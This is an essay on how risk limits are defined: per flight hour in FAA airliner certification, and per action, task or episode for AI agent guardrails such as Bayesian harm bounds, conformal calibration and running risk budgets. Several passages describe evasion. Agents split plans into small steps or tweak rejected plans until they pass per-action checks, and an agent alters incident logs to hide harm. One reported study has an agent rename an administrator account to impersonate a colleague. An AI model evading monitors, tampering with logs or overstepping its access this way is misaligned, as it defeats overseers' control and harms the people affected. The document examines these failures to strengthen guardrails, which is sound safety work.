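The maker of a new airliner has to show that every catastrophic failure condition has an average probability of about 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. A failure condition is a state, such as the loss of all hydraulic power, that results from one or more failures or errors and affects the airplane or the people in or near it. It is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the airplane. The limit applies to each condition separately, so an airplane with a hundred catastrophic conditions could meet it and still have a combined rate of 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

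The figure comes from guidance in the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) document *System Design and Analysis* (2024), which engineers know as AC 25.1309-1B. US regulations themselves require only that catastrophic failure conditions be "extremely improbable" and that no single failure can cause one. The FAA issued the guidance alongside *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an amendment that standardized the safety criteria for the systems of large airplanes.

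### From the life of a fleet to an hour

The FAA describes an extremely improbable condition as one that nobody should expect during the total operational life of all airplanes of a given type. This description covers the life of a fleet but the numerical limit is per flight hour, so whether they agree depends on how many hours the fleet will fly. The table compares them for the three most serious classes of failure condition, assuming that each airplane flies 3,000 hours a year for 30 years and that a condition occurs at exactly the maximum allowed rate.

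| Class | FAA's wording, shortened | Limit per flight hour | Expected events, 100 airplanes | Expected events, 10,000 airplanes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major | May occur several times across a number of airplanes | 10⁻⁵ | 90 | 9,000 |
| Hazardous | May occur a few times across all airplanes of the type | 10⁻⁷ | 0.9 | 90 |
| Catastrophic | Not expected across all airplanes of the type | 10⁻⁹ | 0.009 | 0.9 |

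The FAA's verbal definition of "extremely improbable" matches its numerical limit fairly well for a fleet of 100 airplanes. In a fleet of 10,000, a catastrophic condition at that limit has a 59% chance of occurring at least once, which is too high to fit the definition.

Early advocates of the target had the smaller fleet in mind. In a mailing-list post, *Difference between software reliability and astrology*, Ladkin (2024) quotes the reasoning from Lloyd and Tye's *Systematic Safety*, which Britain's Civil Aviation Authority published in 1982. Lloyd and Tye wanted catastrophic system failures to occur "virtually never" in the whole life of a fleet. They assumed 100 aircraft of a type, each flying 3,000 hours a year, and up to 100 catastrophic conditions, each with a probability of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The fleet would then have one catastrophe about every 33 years. Ladkin points out that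 fleets are now much larger, with more than 11,000 Boeing 737s delivered. With the other assumptions unchanged, a fleet of 10,000 would have three catastrophes a year.

The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to the certification of Concorde. British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly 10% of them to aircraft systems. They reasoned that the systems of a new design should do no worse, which gave 10⁻⁷ per hour for all systems together. Nobody could check that total without analysing every hazard on the airplane, so the regulators assumed no more than 100 catastrophic conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*, which includes the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's counterpart to the US guidance, acknowledges that the figure of 100 was chosen "arbitrarily". The FAA adopted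 the approach in 1982.

FAA has kept the values because it considers the resulting safety record acceptable, but it doesn't treat them as goals for the accident rate. A calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the condition can occur. The calculation covers only causes FAA calls "statistically controllable". FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on crew errors, and it relies on disciplined development methods to find design mistakes. JAA's *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities, excludes software because engineers cannot tell how many errors, or what kinds, remain in a program. An AI system's own mistakes would largely fall outside the calculation too.

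### Calculating the average

The FAA defines the average probability per flight hour as the number of times a condition is expected to occur in the life of all airplanes of a type, divided by the total hours they will fly. Engineers can't count events that haven't happened, so they calculate the figure from an average flight.

Analysts first estimate the average flight duration, which is total flight hours divided by total flights, and the time spent in each phase, such as take-off, cruise and landing. They then calculate the probability that each component fails during a flight of average duration. If a component's failure rate differs between phases, they multiply each phase's rate by its duration and add the results. If this sum is s, the probability that a component working at the start of the flight fails during it is 1 − exp(−s).

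Some faults stay hidden for many flights. For these, engineers must include the chance that the component had already failed before departure:

P(failed by end of flight) = P(failed before) + (1 − P(failed before)) × (1 − exp(−s))

This probability rises from flight to flight until a check finds the fault. Engineers therefore calculate the probability of the whole failure condition for each of the N flights in a suitable period, such as the interval between checks or the life of the airplane. Finally they take the average and divide it by the average duration T:

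average probability per flight hour = (P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N) / (N × T)

Suppose that losing a pump and its backup together would be catastrophic. The pump fails at a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and the crew notices at once. The backup fails at 10⁻⁷ per hour, and a failure goes unnoticed until technicians check it every 1,000 hours. The probability that the backup has failed rises from almost zero to 10⁻⁴ between checks, and averages 5 × 10⁻⁵. Flights last 2.5 hours on average, so the pump has a 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of failing on any one flight. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing both is 1.25 × 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, and the design passes. With a check every 10,000 hours, the result would be 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. The design would then fail, even though the FAA may accept results up to three times the limit because failure data are imprecise.

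A pump failure is a demand on the backup, so this calculation multiplies the demand rate by the backup's average probability of failure, as IEC 61508 does for low demand functions.

An average over many flights can hide a period of high risk. The FAA therefore adds two limits for catastrophic conditions that need only two failures, one of which can stay hidden for more than one flight. The probability of the hidden failure must not exceed one in 1,000, and once it has occurred, the remaining risk must not exceed about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. In an FAA example, a component with a hidden failure rate of 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour goes 1,000 hours between checks. The other failure has a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour, and flights last 2.5 hours. The probability of both failures is 10⁻⁹ per flight, or 4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which is within the target. The FAA still rejects the design because, by the end of the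 interval between checks, there would be a 0.4% chance that the airplane was flying with the hidden failure, so that one more failure would be catastrophic.

### Failures that matter only in part of a flight

Some failures can do harm only during a particular phase of flight. The failure of an automatic landing system may be harmless during cruise but could destroy the airplane just above the runway. For such failures, the FAA doesn't let the manufacturer spread the risk over the whole flight. The requirement applies per flight, and to compare the risk per flight with the hourly limits, the manufacturer divides it by one hour, however long the flight is.

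A landing failure might have a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight on an airplane whose flights average ten hours. Dividing by ten hours gives 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, which meets the target, but the FAA requires dividing by one hour, which gives 5 × 10⁻⁹ and misses it.

The JAA had a stricter rule for functions used only in operations such as take-off or landing. It based the acceptable probability on the operation's actual duration. For a six-minute landing, this seems to mean dividing by a tenth of an hour. The table applies all three methods to the same failure.

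| Average flight | Divide by flight length | Divide by one hour | Divide by six minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 hours | 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 30 minutes | 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁹ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ |

For the ten-hour flight, the strictest and loosest results differ by a factor of 100, although the chance of a crash on each landing is the same in all of them. The FAA's rule is stricter than averaging for flights longer than an hour and more lenient for shorter ones.

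The FAA likewise restricts averaging risk over weather conditions. Manufacturers should usually assign a probability of 1 to conditions the airplane is designed for, such as landing in very low visibility. They cannot argue that a landing system is safe enough because fog is rare.

### Longer flights and flight cycles

A calculation based on the average flight can also understate risk when risk rises faster than flight length. The FAA gives the example of a fluid leak that may become critical only on a longer-than-average flight. If the fluid lasts eight hours and the average flight takes five, the calculation shows no danger. In such cases, the FAA requires a model that represents a flight of average risk instead of average length. For twin-engine airplanes on routes far from a diversion airport, manufacturers must use the maximum flight duration with the longest diversion.

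The error can be large even without a sudden threshold. If an accident requires two components to fail on the same flight, its probability rises roughly with the square of the flight's length. Suppose half the flights last two hours and half last ten. The square of the average length, six hours, is 36, but the average of the squares is 52. A calculation based on a six-hour flight therefore understates the risk by about 30%.

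Other failures, such as that of a part that wears each time the landing gear comes down, depend on the number of flights and hardly at all on the hours. The FAA normally measures the exposure time of a hidden failure in flight hours, but requires flight cycles for failures that depend on them. A check every 1,000 hours allows 100 landings between checks on an airplane that makes ten-hour flights, but 1,000 on one that makes one-hour flights.

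The FAA also lists standard probabilities that makers can use for outside events, some per flight, some per flight hour and some in both units. Rejected take-offs and strong crosswinds have a probability per flight only, while the most severe gusts have one per flight hour. Where an event has both, the flight length implied by the two figures varies from event to event. A lavatory fire has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, which implies flights of about 1.7 hours. The figures for exceeding the maximum operating speed imply 6.7 hours, and those for having to jettison fuel imply 0.6 hours. A maker who converted one of these figures using the airplane's own average flight length could therefore get a different answer from the one in the FAA's list.

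### Satellite navigation

International requirements for satellite navigation use different units at different points in a single flight. They also treat two kinds of failure separately. In a loss of integrity, the system gives a misleading position without warning the crew in time. In a loss of continuity, the service stops unexpectedly during an operation that needs it.

The integrity requirement applies per hour en route. Near landing it applies per approach, because an approach is a single operation with a clear beginning and end, and its danger depends little on how long the airplane cruised beforehand. The continuity requirement near landing applies per 15 seconds, which limits how often the signal may drop out when a sudden loss matters most.

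The numbers are hard to compare without converting them. An hour contains 240 periods of 15 seconds, so a hypothetical continuity limit of 10⁻⁶ per 15 seconds would allow a probability of losing the signal of up to 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ over an hour, or 10⁻⁵ over an approach lasting two and a half minutes. Neither figure can simply be added to the integrity risk, because a crew can often abandon the approach if it knows it has lost the signal, but doesn't know it should if its position is misleading.

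### Criticism of the one-hour rule

The most detailed criticism of FAA's method comes from MathPages, a website whose author helped update the aviation industry's main guide to safety assessment. MathPages' *Probability for Regulatory Requirements* argues that regulators divide by flight length in order to control deaths per passenger-mile. If c is the probability of a catastrophe per flight, V the airplane's speed and T the length of the flight in hours, then

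deaths per passenger-mile = c / (V × T)

The number of passengers cancels out, assuming everyone on board dies. Large airliners all cruise at about 500 miles per hour, so their speed V is nearly constant, and c/T can be used as a single measure for both long-haul and short-haul airplanes. At 10⁻⁹ per flight hour, one failure condition would cause about two deaths per trillion passenger-miles.

On this view, it doesn't matter when during the flight the danger arises. MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* compares two systems on an airplane with ten-hour flights. The first has a hazard rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour throughout. The second has a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the first 30 minutes and zero afterwards. Both have a probability of 10⁻⁸ per flight, so over ten million flight hours each has a one in 100 chance of causing a catastrophe. Under the one-hour rule, however, the first system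 scores 10⁻⁹ and passes, while the second scores 10⁻⁸ and fails.

Dividing by flight length already penalizes short-haul airplanes for taking off more often. If the same two systems are on an airplane with two-hour flights, the steady one still scores 10⁻⁹, but the take-off one scores 5 × 10⁻⁹ because the airplane takes off five times as often per flight hour.

MathPages' *Changes in Appendix F of AC 25.1309-1B* reports that an expert group removed an earlier exception of this kind in 2002, that the FAA restored it in its 2022 draft, and that several people objected during the public consultation. It also says that the FAA never properly answered them and that the rule puts the US at odds with Europe. The guidance explains only that makers should meet the criteria under the specific conditions, "rather than allowing the risk to be averaged out".

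MathPages is right that the rule does not follow from deaths per passenger-mile. But averaging lets a long-haul airplane have a landing system ten times as likely to cause a crash on each landing as that of an airplane on one-hour flights. A regulator could reasonably reject that, particularly since the short-haul airplane's safer system would show that a better one was possible. The choice of one hour is harder to defend. It limits the risk of each landing to 10⁻⁹ only because aviation risk is customarily stated by the hour. If regulators stated the same target per minute, it would be 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹, and dividing by one minute would make the limit per landing 60 times stricter. A separate limit per landing, with its own justification, would avoid this.

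### Criticism of Appendix F

MathPages also criticizes how the calculation in Appendix F of the guidance handles hidden faults. The 2002 and 2022 drafts calculated the probability that a fault is present on each flight and took the average. FAA rewrote this part after the consultation. For a component whose state is unknown at departure, the published formula takes the probability of failure by the end of a flight, without specifying which one, and divides it by the total number of flights. MathPages calls the result incoherent and suspects that FAA meant to calculate how often faults arise.

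The difference can be very large. For example, suppose a hidden fault occurs at a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour on an airplane that makes two-hour flights and is checked every 1,000 flights. The average probability that the fault is present on a flight is about 10⁻⁴, or 5 × 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. If the published formula refers to the last flight before the check, it gives only 10⁻⁷ per flight hour. The limit for a major failure condition is 10⁻⁵ per flight hour, so the older method would reject the design and the published one would accept it.

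To show why the presence of a fault matters, MathPages describes a condition that arises seven times in the life of a fleet and leaves an airplane one failure away from catastrophe. If technicians find it after ten flights each time, the fleet makes 70 flights with the fault. If they find it after 10,000 flights, the fleet makes 70,000. The risk is a thousand times greater in the second case, even though the fault arises equally often.

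The FAA's text supports both readings. Its definition counts how many times a condition occurs, which suggests counting new faults. But the third step in Appendix F starts with calculating the probability for each flight, adding these up and dividing by the number of flights, and the appendix notes that a hidden fault makes the condition more likely with every flight. The FAA's example with the two failures also multiplies by the full probability that the hidden fault is present. The older method is therefore the safer interpretation. The distinction matters little for catastrophic conditions as a whole, because a crash does not go unnoticed, but it matters for the hidden faults that contribute to one. In the pump example, applying the published formula to the backup alone would make the design look 200 times as safe as it is.

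### What the flight hour depends on

Despite these disputes, the flight hour works well enough in aviation because an hour of flying is much the same from one day to the next. The FAA's calculation treats an airplane's life as a sequence of average flights. Each flight has one take-off and usually one landing, and airliners cruise at similar speeds, so hours convert fairly reliably into flights or miles. Makers can estimate how many airplanes they will sell and how much each will fly. Some fleets, such as the Boeing 737's, have grown beyond what regulators once imagined, but building thousands of airliners takes decades, which leaves time to notice the growth.

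Similarity between runs is the condition most likely to hold for some AI agents. An agent that processes the same kind of invoice all day has an average run roughly comparable to an average flight. A general-purpose agent may spend one hour reading documents and the next changing settings on a live server, so its average hour depends on what customers ask for. The number of copies is even less predictable, because an operator can start thousands of instances without building anything.

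The pace of operation is the least stable of all. No airline can fit a thousand landings into a flight hour, but faster chips or a new version of the software can multiply an agent's actions per hour. A limit per instance-hour would then cover far more actions than it did when the developer tested the agent. For an agent whose risk lies mainly in one kind of action, such as making payments, a landing is a closer parallel than a flight hour. A developer could limit the risk of each payment instead of averaging it over hours in which the agent only reads.

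## Bounds per action

Another advantage of a limit on each payment is that a guardrail can enforce it before the money leaves the account. The action is the last point at which software can prevent a harm. *PASTABench* (2026), a test for systems that monitor AI agents, notes that evaluations of whole trajectories usually produce a verdict only after the run has ended, when it is too late to intervene.

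A check on each action can also take account of the specific situation. Developers cannot test a model on every input it might receive, and an average error rate can hide a few very dangerous actions. A model that causes harm once in a million actions on average could still be almost certain to cause harm with its next action. A guardrail therefore has to estimate how likely a particular action is to cause harm in its particular situation. If these estimates are reliable for every action, whatever happened earlier, the union bound turns them into a limit on the probability of harm over any longer stretch of activity.

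### The most pessimistic plausible theory

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, worked out the mathematics of such a guardrail. It considers many theories, each a probabilistic account of how the world produces the data. The guardrail gives each theory a prior probability and updates it as data arrive:

posterior probability of a theory ∝ its prior probability × the probability it gave to the observed data

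Each theory also implies a probability that the proposed action will cause harm. Bengio and colleagues compare the theories to a committee of wise people, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. A vote fails if the member who is right is in the minority. Always following the member who predicts the most harm is safe, but one member with a far-fetched theory could then block every action. The guardrail therefore uses the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, and rejects the action if its probability of harm under that theory exceeds a threshold C.

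Suppose an agent proposes to delete a folder, C is 1%, and the guardrail has three theories about what the folder contains.

| Theory | Posterior | Probability of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary files | 90% | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Records with a recent backup | 9% | 10⁻³ | 9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| The only copy of customer records | 1% | 0.2 | 2 × 10⁻³ |

The products add up to 0.2%, which is the average probability of harm, so a guardrail that used the average would allow the deletion.

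The paper gives two ways to choose a pessimistic theory. If the data are independent samples from a fixed source, the guardrail can take the theory with the largest product. In the example this is the last one, so the estimate is 20% and the guardrail rejects the deletion. Once there are enough data, this estimate is never below the true probability, but the theorem doesn't give that number. An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are rarely independent samples from a fixed source.

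The other method doesn't need independent data. It ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction k of the combined posterior of that theory and all those ranked above it. The estimate is the highest probability of harm under any theory it keeps. With k at 0.05, the last theory in the table drops out because its posterior is below 5%, so the estimate is 10⁻³ and the deletion goes ahead. With k at 0.005, the theory stays and the guardrail rejects the deletion.

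This method works because data generated by the true theory seldom make that theory look very implausible. The chance that its posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. If k is smaller than δ times that prior, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays on the list and the estimate is never too low. This requires the true theory to have a prior above zero. If its prior is one in a thousand and δ is 1%, k has to be below 10⁻⁵.

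The guarantee combines two units. The threshold C applies to each action, but δ covers the guardrail's whole period of operation. Over n actions, therefore,

P(at least one harmful action) ≤ δ + nC

With δ at 1% and C at 10⁻⁵, the limit is 2% for a run of 1,000 actions and 3% for a run of 2,000.

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrails on a simulated game in which an agent chose among ten options up to 25 times per episode. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the episode. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with k close to 0 rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions and little reward. With k close to 1, it rarely intervened and explosions were frequent. The game had only 1,024 possible hidden settings, whereas computing posteriors over theories of the real world is an unsolved problem. Stopping an agent from learning where the guardrail's estimates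 are wrong is also unsolved.

### From one answer to a whole deployment

A guardrail of this kind needs a trustworthy source of probabilities. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI for this purpose. It consists of a world model that generates theories to explain data and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. Its training objective doesn't depend on the effects its answers have on the world, which should keep it from developing goals of its own. As a guardrail, it would block another system's action if the probability of harm crossed a threshold, or if harm was plausible under any reasonable interpretation of the safety goals. The plan is to adapt existing language models first and later train a Scientist AI from scratch, because models that imitate people might also acquire human-like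 goals.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, gave this design two thresholds. The threshold α applies to each query. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates the probability of a specified harmful event H if it releases the answer and if it withholds it. It then compares the two in log-odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

increase = logit P(H if released) − logit P(H if withheld), or 0 if this is negative

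The system withholds the answer if the increase in the log-odds of H is α or more. When probabilities are small, this increase measures relative change. It is 0.69 when the probability of H rises from one in a million to two in a million, and 0.70 when it rises from 1% to 2%. The guardrail treats these almost identically, although the second adds 10,000 times as much probability. α therefore doesn't correspond to a fixed probability of harm per answer unless the background risk is known. The comparison also assumes that withholding is the cautious choice, which may not be true for an AI that balances an electricity grid.

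The other threshold, A_safe, applies to the whole guarded deployment. It limits how much higher the log-odds of H can be when the guarded system runs as designed than when it withholds every answer. Both log-odds are the estimates of an ideal reasoner with the same prior and data as the trained predictor, not the predictor's own, since a predictor that underestimates harm would also underestimate its own danger. A predictor counts as dangerous if its guarded deployment raises the log-odds by more than A_safe.

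The main theorem limits the chance that training produces such a predictor:

P(dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialized ones with about the same training loss. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can raise that share. If one in a billion predictors is dangerous at the start and training can raise that share at most a thousandfold, the limit is one in a million. The unit of exposure here is one training run, and if a run produced a dangerous predictor, every copy of it would be dangerous.

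Nobody can currently calculate either factor directly, so Bengio and colleagues argue instead that both should be small. They consider only harms that need many coordinated errors, and exclude honest mistakes. In one example, a chatbot gradually damages the mental health of 100 users, which would require the guardrail to miss 100 critical messages for each user. If each error had a 1% chance and the errors were independent, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only an illustration. The theorem doesn't assume independence, and a predictor with a single blind spot for gradual manipulation could miss all 10,000 messages.

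The theorem does not derive A_safe from α. According to another result in the paper, with enough computing power the predictor approaches the ideal reasoner and its deployment stays within A_safe. But this assumes that the ideal reasoner's own guarded deployment stays within A_safe, which meeting α on every query doesn't guarantee. The paper acknowledges that many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable total. If the increases add, 100 answers that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.1 would multiply the odds by about 22,000, from one in a million to about 2%. For a deployment of limited length, developers could divide A_safe among the answers, but they would first have to show how the increases combine.

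### Calibration on recorded actions

A simpler approach sets the threshold from past data. *CORA* (Feng, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail for agents that operate a phone by tapping, typing and swiping. One model gives each proposed action a risk score. Actions that score below the threshold go ahead, and a second model reviews the others and recommends stopping, reconsidering or asking the user.

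The threshold comes from a method called conformal risk control. The user chooses a budget b, such as 5%. The system then looks at n recorded actions with known labels and selects the highest threshold for which

(harmful actions below the threshold + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ b

The expected rate of harmful executed actions is then at most b, if the recorded actions and the next one are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. This holds however poor the risk scores are, because bad scores only lead to a stricter threshold. But the bound is an average over actions, so it permits an action that is certain to do harm as long as such actions are rare. The Bayesian guardrail's guarantee instead applies to each action in its context. Exchangeability fails when steps in a run depend on each other or when users install new apps. Feng and colleagues keep related steps together when dividing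 their data and give more weight to apps that are common in real use, but they don't claim that this fully restores the guarantee.

With a 5% budget, the system executed about 90% of 1,075 test actions, and 2.42% of all test actions were both harmful and executed. When the evaluation also included the second model, this rate was 5.67% at the same threshold, which is over budget. This may be because the second model let some rejected actions proceed, which the calibration of the first model's threshold doesn't cover.

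The rate counts harmful executed actions as a share of all proposed actions, including those the guardrail stopped. If a guardrail with a 1% budget stopped nine actions in ten, a tenth of the actions it executed could be harmful. Counting harmful actions as a share of executed actions instead can reverse a ranking. On 150 tasks designed to tempt agents into harm, 4.37% of all steps under CORA were harmful and executed, compared with 3.58% for the unguarded AutoGLM agent. As a share of executed steps, CORA's rate was lower, at 5.34% against 6.42%, because the unguarded agent executed 44% of its steps and CORA 80%.

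### Many small risks

Suppose the threshold is 10⁻⁴ and an agent takes 1,000 actions, each with an independent 9 × 10⁻⁵ probability of harm. Every action passes, but the chance that at least one causes harm is 8.6%. An instance in the example fleet takes 1,000 actions an hour, so after a day the chance that it has caused harm is about 88%. The simulated game had the same problem: explosions were still common when C was 0.1, even with a guardrail that was given the true probability of harm for every action. Twenty-five actions at that limit have a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

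Most actions are normally far below the threshold, so these are worst cases. But if an agent adjusts each rejected plan until it passes, the plans that pass will often be just below the threshold.

The simplest remedy is a stricter threshold. To keep the total risk for 1,000 actions to 10⁻⁴, the guardrail could reject any action above 10⁻⁷, but it would then stop many that are reasonable on their own. It could also account for what has already happened in the run. *DreamGuard* (2026), a guardrail for language-model agents, scores each proposed action separately for immediate hazard and for risk accumulated over the run, then allows, holds or blocks it. This helps when earlier actions make later ones more dangerous, but it doesn't necessarily limit the total. Even if the estimates fully account for history, 1,000 actions at 9 × 10⁻⁵ each still carry a total risk of 8.6%.

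A guardrail can limit the probability of harm over a whole run by keeping a running total. It starts with a budget for the run, subtracts the estimated probability of harm of each action it allows, and blocks any action whose estimate exceeds what remains. With a budget of 10⁻³, it would allow 11 actions at 9 × 10⁻⁵ each and block the twelfth. Alternatively, the agent could take one action at 5 × 10⁻⁴ and thousands at 10⁻⁸. If none of the estimates is too low, the probability of harm over the run is at most the budget, however many actions the agent takes.

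*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail with a shared budget of this kind. Before each step, the guardrail samples possible outcomes and scores how dangerous each would be. It then checks whether a weighted average of the worst scores fits within the remaining budget. If one of 100 outcomes scores 50 and the rest score 0, the plain average is 0.5, but the average of the worst five is 10. With Llama 3 70B, the guardrail reduced the success rate of attacks through direct instructions from 88% to 44%, and of attacks hidden in material the agent reads from 46% to 14%.

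The budget is not a harm bound, however, because the scores are not probabilities. The guardrail also deducts the score of the outcome that actually occurs, not the estimate it used for the check. The score depends partly on the tool and its arguments, so a risky call may use some of the budget even when it ends well. But to the extent that the score depends on the outcome, an agent can repeat the same risky call until it ends badly.

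Every running total also needs a starting point. If an operator resets the total at the start of each task, the limit is in effect per task, although the guardrail enforces it one action at a time.

### One script or a hundred commands

The number of actions depends on how the software divides up the work. An agent can delete 100 files with 100 separate commands or with one script. If each deletion has a 5 × 10⁻⁵ chance of causing harm, a guardrail that blocks any action with a risk above 10⁻⁴ allows all 100 commands but blocks the script, which has a total risk of about 5 × 10⁻³. An agent under pressure to finish its work could learn to split its plans into smaller steps to get past it. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents in long conversations, warns that a harmful goal can be spread over steps that each look plausible.

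Combining several steps into one action causes a different problem. A guardrail that checks a script once has to predict everything the script will do, and may be unable to stop it partway through. One call can also start a program that keeps acting for days. At the other extreme, CORA counts each tap by a phone agent as an action, and one payment may take a dozen taps. A limit of 10⁻⁴ per action therefore covers much less activity for a phone agent than for an agent that writes scripts.

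A running total largely solves this problem, because 100 deletions at 5 × 10⁻⁵ each use as much of the budget as one script at 5 × 10⁻³. The estimates still have to be consistent, and a guardrail that analyzes long scripts less reliably may not give the same total for the script as for the separate deletions.

Developers could also count irreversible effects instead of commands, much as *Insuring Every Action* does. Deleting 100 files that have no backup then counts as 100 events, whether the agent uses one command or many. But a reversible action can have irreversible consequences. An agent that gives an outsider access to a folder can revoke that access five minutes later, but it can't undo any copying the outsider has already done.

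### Harm that comes later

A per-action bound also has to specify which later events count as the action's harm. In the main example in their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues look only at the state immediately after the action:

P(harm) = sum over next states of P(next state given the action) × P(harm in that state)

This definition attributes an explosion or a mistaken payment to the action that caused it, but it misses harm that builds up slowly. In the chatbot example, each message leaves the user only slightly more vulnerable, so no single next state looks harmful. The mathematics allows broader definitions of harm, but a guardrail trained on data about immediate harm would still miss such cases. Feng and colleagues label each step without looking at what happened afterwards, although a step can count as harmful if it clearly advances an unsafe outcome. They also designed their tasks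 to make the harm identifiable at a single step, so good results on them provide little evidence about slow plans.

A guardrail could instead estimate, at each action, the probability that harm ever follows, but summing these estimates counts the same harm many times. Suppose a task consists of 49 harmless actions and a final payment with a 10⁻⁴ probability of harm. At each of the 50 actions, the probability of eventual harm is about 10⁻⁴, so the estimates sum to 5 × 10⁻³, fifty times the true probability. A guardrail that capped the running total at 10⁻³ would stop the agent after ten actions, all of them harmless.

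With this definition, the estimates don't need to be added together, since the estimate for the first action already covers the whole task. But the guardrail then has to predict everything the agent will do afterwards, so the bound is really a limit per task.

The 2026 design assigns each action only the difference it makes to the harm, which it finds by comparing release with withholding. This doesn't fully solve the problem. If the payment requires all 49 earlier steps, withholding any one of them prevents the harm, so the design still assigns each step the full 10⁻⁴. If the agent would reach the same outcome by another route that the guardrail fails to catch, withholding a step makes no difference, so the design assigns that step nothing.

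Another option is to assign each harm to one step by convention. *DreamGuard* uses the earliest step that would trigger a concrete hazard. *PASTABench* marks two points in each run: the first observable sign of risk and the point beyond which continuing would lead to irreversible harm. A limit could count each harm once, at the second point, while the guardrail's monitoring for it starts at the first. This works well if there is a clear point of no return, which the chatbot example may not have.

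When harm comes later, an agent also has time to hide it, for instance by altering the log in which operators record incidents. Until the log first fails, the theory that harm means real damage and the theory that it means a log entry fit the data equally well. A pessimistic guardrail with a small enough k keeps both theories, so it can reject a damaging action even if the log would never show the damage. The 2024 paper suggests treating tampering with the log as a harm in itself.

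### Actions with unequal stakes

Reading a file and deleting a database each count as one action, so a threshold of 10⁻⁴ per action applies equally to both, though at worst the first may waste a minute and the second may put a company out of business. A harm rate averaged over actions also falls when harmless actions are added. When Feng and colleagues combined their 150 harmful tasks with 150 harmless ones, giving the steps of each set equal weight, their system's harm rate fell from 4.37% to 2.19%, although it let through the same harmful actions.

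The rate per action also depends on the situation. *AURA-Eval* (2026) stopped agents' runs at safety-critical moments and asked 20 models what they would do next. The most advanced models chose an unsafe action 5–7% of the time when there was a safe way to fulfil the request, and 27–40% when there was none. A developer could therefore report very different rates per action for the same model, depending on which situations the test included.

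One option is to set different thresholds for different actions, such as 10⁻³ for reading a file and 10⁻⁷ for deleting a database. The right threshold depends on more than the tool's name, since deleting a test database may be routine. *AURA-Eval* varies the intensity and scale of the possible harm, how vulnerable the target is, how much other systems depend on it, whether anyone is supervising and whether the action can be reversed. A guardrail would have to assess most of these factors from context to select a threshold.

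Weighting each probability by the severity of the harm, as CASEL does, avoids the need for a separate threshold for each tool. But this adds mild and severe harms into one total, so an operator who wants to rule out a disaster still needs a separate limit for it. Counting only irreversible actions removes most of the dilution, but an email to a colleague and a transfer of the company's savings would still count equally, since both are irreversible.

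## Bounds per task and per episode

Steps that look harmless individually can cause harm together. In an example from *DreamGuard*, an agent exposes confidential data by finding an internal file, moving it to a workspace folder and later creating a public link. With a limit per action, someone has to decide which of the three steps carries the risk. A limit on the whole run avoids this question, because a run that leaks the file counts as one harmful run.

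Customers also think in terms of completed tasks. Someone who asks an agent to book a trip cares about the chance that the booking goes wrong, not the chance that any single click does. An insurer covering the agent's mistakes would need to know how many bookings it makes and how often one leads to a claim.

### Tasks, episodes and unfinished work

A task is defined by its goal, and an episode by when the system starts and stops. An assistant that answers 40 emails in one session completes 40 tasks in one episode. A software migration that stops every evening for two weeks is one task spread over 14 episodes. A limit of 10⁻⁴ per task allows the email session a total risk of 4 × 10⁻³ and the migration 10⁻⁴. The same limit per episode allows the session 10⁻⁴ and the migration 1.4 × 10⁻³. ARIA's sample limit applies to a trajectory, so it is closer to a per-episode limit.

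A limit per task has to cover tasks that the agent never finishes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed the administrator account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to someone else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and 98 actions, but only two actions, renaming the account and sending the message, changed anything outside the agent. An operator who divided harmful tasks by completed tasks might leave this run out, even though nobody restored the account.

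### Calibrating whole runs

Opoku and Banahene (2026), in *ToolChain-CRC*, set a limit for whole runs using conformal risk control, the method that CORA applies to single actions. Each step of a run receives a risk score between 0 and 1, for instance from a check on whether a retrieved document supports the question. The method combines the scores of all T steps:

run score = 1 − (1 − s₁) × (1 − s₂) × … × (1 − s_T)

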